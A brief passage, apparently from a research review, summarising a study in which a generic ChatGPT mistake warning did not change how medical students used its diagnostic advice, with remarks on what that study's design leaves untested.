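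In the closest study in that table, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, with or without the standard warning that it can make mistakes. The warning did not change how the students used the advice. It didn't state an error rate or indicate which diagnoses to check, so the result doesn't show how students would respond to either.
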